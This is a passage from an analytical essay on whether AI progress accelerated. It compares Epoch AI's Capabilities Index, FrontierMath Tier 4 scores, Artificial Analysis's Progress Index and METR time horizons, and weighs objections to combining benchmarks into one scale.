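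On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on that kind of task, but notes that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which makes any break hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming problems. A program can check answers to such problems, so developers can train models on them directly.

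Those three measures also overlap. The mathematics index and the ECI both draw on FrontierMath, and the ECI's current inputs include METR's time horizon. The agreement among the three measures is good evidence that something changed in mathematics and programming in 2024, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index beside Tier 4

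According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI now combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing is zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest reachable score is one. For the original FrontierMath problems, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* also guards against floors and ceilings by requiring a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives a 90% interval for every other model.

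The same document shows how much benchmarks differ in steepness. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, are equally difficult on this scale, at 145.4. But a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI has measured the record rising 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Its earlier analysis found that the pace rose in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The pace has barely changed since then. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, nearly 15 points a year in both periods.

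The Tier 4 record rose far more steeply over the second period. This table gives both measures for the same models. The last column uses the earlier adjustment, which scores results on the original test against only the 29 problems that needed no correction.

| Released | Model | ECI (90% interval) | Tier 4 score | Log-odds, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | 146.4 (144.2–147.9) | 6.25% | −2.2 |
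| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 13% | −1.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 19% | −0.8 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 38% | 0.5 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 72.5% (corrected set) | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 88% (corrected set) | 2.0 |

GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are almost level on the ECI, but GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score is nearly twice as high. Most of that difference comes from corrections to the problems.

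From o4-mini to Fable 5, the ECI rose by 16 points and the adjusted log-odds by 4.2, or about 0.26 per ECI point. Tier 4 is thus steeper than ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. At a slope of 0.26, a score rises from 20% to 80% over about 11 ECI points, which takes nine months at the usual pace. The climb in the Tier 4 record therefore looks much like what an unchanged pace would produce on a steep benchmark.

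This comparison is slightly circular because Tier 4 is one of the ECI's 59 inputs. The index is also too imprecise to reveal a short burst of progress. Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress, while o4-mini's is 3.7. Estimates for the newest models will probably stay less certain until scores on harder benchmarks rise above the floor. Epoch AI also refits the whole scale whenever new results come in, and warns that a model's value may therefore shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

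### Artificial Analysis's Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a scale of the same kind, the Progress Index v1, on 27 October 2026, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. The company changes the tests between versions, which keeps the index useful for comparing current models but makes it unsuitable for tracking progress over time. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, and 57 on version 5.

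Some of the changes move scores in a predictable direction. Version 5 of the index uses only 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. A model that matched that score and solved all 30 removed questions would score 84% on the full set.

The Progress Index is supposed to stay consistent over time so that people can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis estimates it with item response theory, the family of statistical models from educational testing that the ECI also uses. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the index against release dates, uses it to compare countries, and tracks the cost of reaching a given level over time. The company's launch article and list of indexes don't name the anchor models or explain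 how the fit treats scores near the floor, both of which a reader would need to know to judge a change of slope.

*AI Trends* charts each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. If developers add higher effort settings over time, such a chart will rise partly because the newest models do more computing per task.

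### A measure in natural units

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. An hour of human work means something outside the test, so a doubling of the horizon in four months is easier to interpret than a gain of five index points.

Ability scales and time horizons agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between their ability scale and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models, then checked it on the rest. The scale accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so gaining 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

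METR's series also sped up in 2024, though estimates of the change vary. By METR's figures, the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% acceleration, while Epoch AI's analysis found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Time horizons also have a ceiling, which AISI reached with its own version of the measure when it tested Mythos Preview. Past that point, a graph of horizons can't show an acceleration until someone builds longer tasks and times them. METR's tasks also come from software work, so a faster rise in its horizons may not hold for other skills.

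### Objections to a common scale

Lizka argues that most benchmark scores can't show whether progress has sped up, because they aren't proportional to what they are supposed to measure. Lizka makes exceptions for measures such as METR's time horizon, studies of how much faster people work with AI, and the profits an AI agent earns.

Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks helps, but is unsure. Benchmarks resemble one another, so 20 that show the same trend may count as only about three pieces of evidence. Benchmark makers also want to tell today's closely matched models apart, which could lead them to write too many tasks around the levels where those models cluster. Averaging wouldn't remove a distortion that most of the benchmarks share.

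A common scale partly solves this problem because the fit estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A cluster of similar tasks then shows up as a steep slope rather than a burst of progress. But equal steps on the scale are equal only if the logistic curve is right. You could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and still predict exactly the same scores.

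Such stretching can turn steady progress into a gradual acceleration, but it can't produce a sudden one. Suppose ability is at 100 and its growth jumps from 1 a month to 2. If someone squares every value, growth at that point jumps from about 200 a month to about 400, which is still a doubling. If ability instead grows by a steady 1 a month, the squared values grow by about 200 a month when ability is 100 and 240 when it is 120, an acceleration that comes entirely from the squaring. A sharp break in 2024 would therefore be fairly safe from Lizka's objection, but the data don't clearly show one, since Epoch AI found that smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

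The scale depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating the pace 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks, but every selection came from the same pool, which probably contains too much mathematics and reasoning. If the whole pool favours skills that developers have worked on, dropping parts of it can't reveal that bias.

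They also looked for signs that developers had trained for particular tests. They compared models' abilities estimated from nine recent benchmarks whose results major AI companies had published with abilities estimated from ten that the companies hadn't mentioned. The estimates from the published benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two to three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

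A single ability score does not capture all the differences between models in Ho and colleagues' results. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models show the reverse pattern. In a separate analysis, Burnham found a second factor in benchmark scores that distinguishes models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness".

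Epoch AI replied in a January 2026 *Data Insights* entry that benchmark scores correlate well even across different domains. Krakauer's point about his own data applies here too, since scores will correlate whenever later models are better at everything. The separate indexes that Epoch AI publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a more practical answer. If only one of them shows faster progress, the acceleration is in that field.

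Progress on a single index can also differ from users' impressions. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step is larger on Ho and colleagues' scale, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

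### Checking one rise: Tier 4 in the summer of 2026

Four checks can show whether a steep rise is a real acceleration. The best candidate among the benchmark records is the rise on Tier 4 from 72.5% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, to 97.6% for Astra in September.

Both scores need to come from the same items and harness. Both do come from the corrected problems. A comparison starting from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March would fail this check, as the nearly identical ECI values of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 suggest. The token budget and tools also need to match, since Epoch AI has raised the budget on this benchmark tenfold before. OpenAI's access to some of the problems matters less here than usual because it developed both models.

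In percentage points, progress slowed from about 8 points a month between November 2025 and April 2026 (using the adjusted score for Gemini 3 Pro) to 5 points a month afterwards. In log-odds, it sped up from 0.35 a month to 0.54, as calculated earlier, but one more wrong answer would have reduced the second figure to 0.40.

If models had started to improve much faster, the speed-up should also appear on tests where scores are far from both the floor and the ceiling. The ECI record rose by less than one point between late April and the end of July, when a steady pace would have added nearly four. That shortfall is well within the margin of error, but it isn't a sign of acceleration. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, two points above Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks earlier. It did much better than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but poorly on Humanity's Last Exam.

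The steady ECI trend also predicts Astra's Tier 4 score fairly closely. At 14 points a year, ECI would rise 3.3 points between the releases of Fable 5 and Astra. At 0.26 log-odds per point, that raises Fable 5's 88% to about 94.5%, or 39 of the 41 problems. Astra solved 40, and a difference of one problem is no evidence that progress sped up.

Astra solved only one problem that no earlier model had solved, and it was in Tier 4. Its advance was mostly that it could solve, in one run, nearly everything that earlier models had solved between them over many runs. This helps anyone who wants to rely on a single model, but it doesn't show that Astra can solve much harder problems. Mathematicians would have to read its solutions to find out whether the additional problems it solved have a technique in common.
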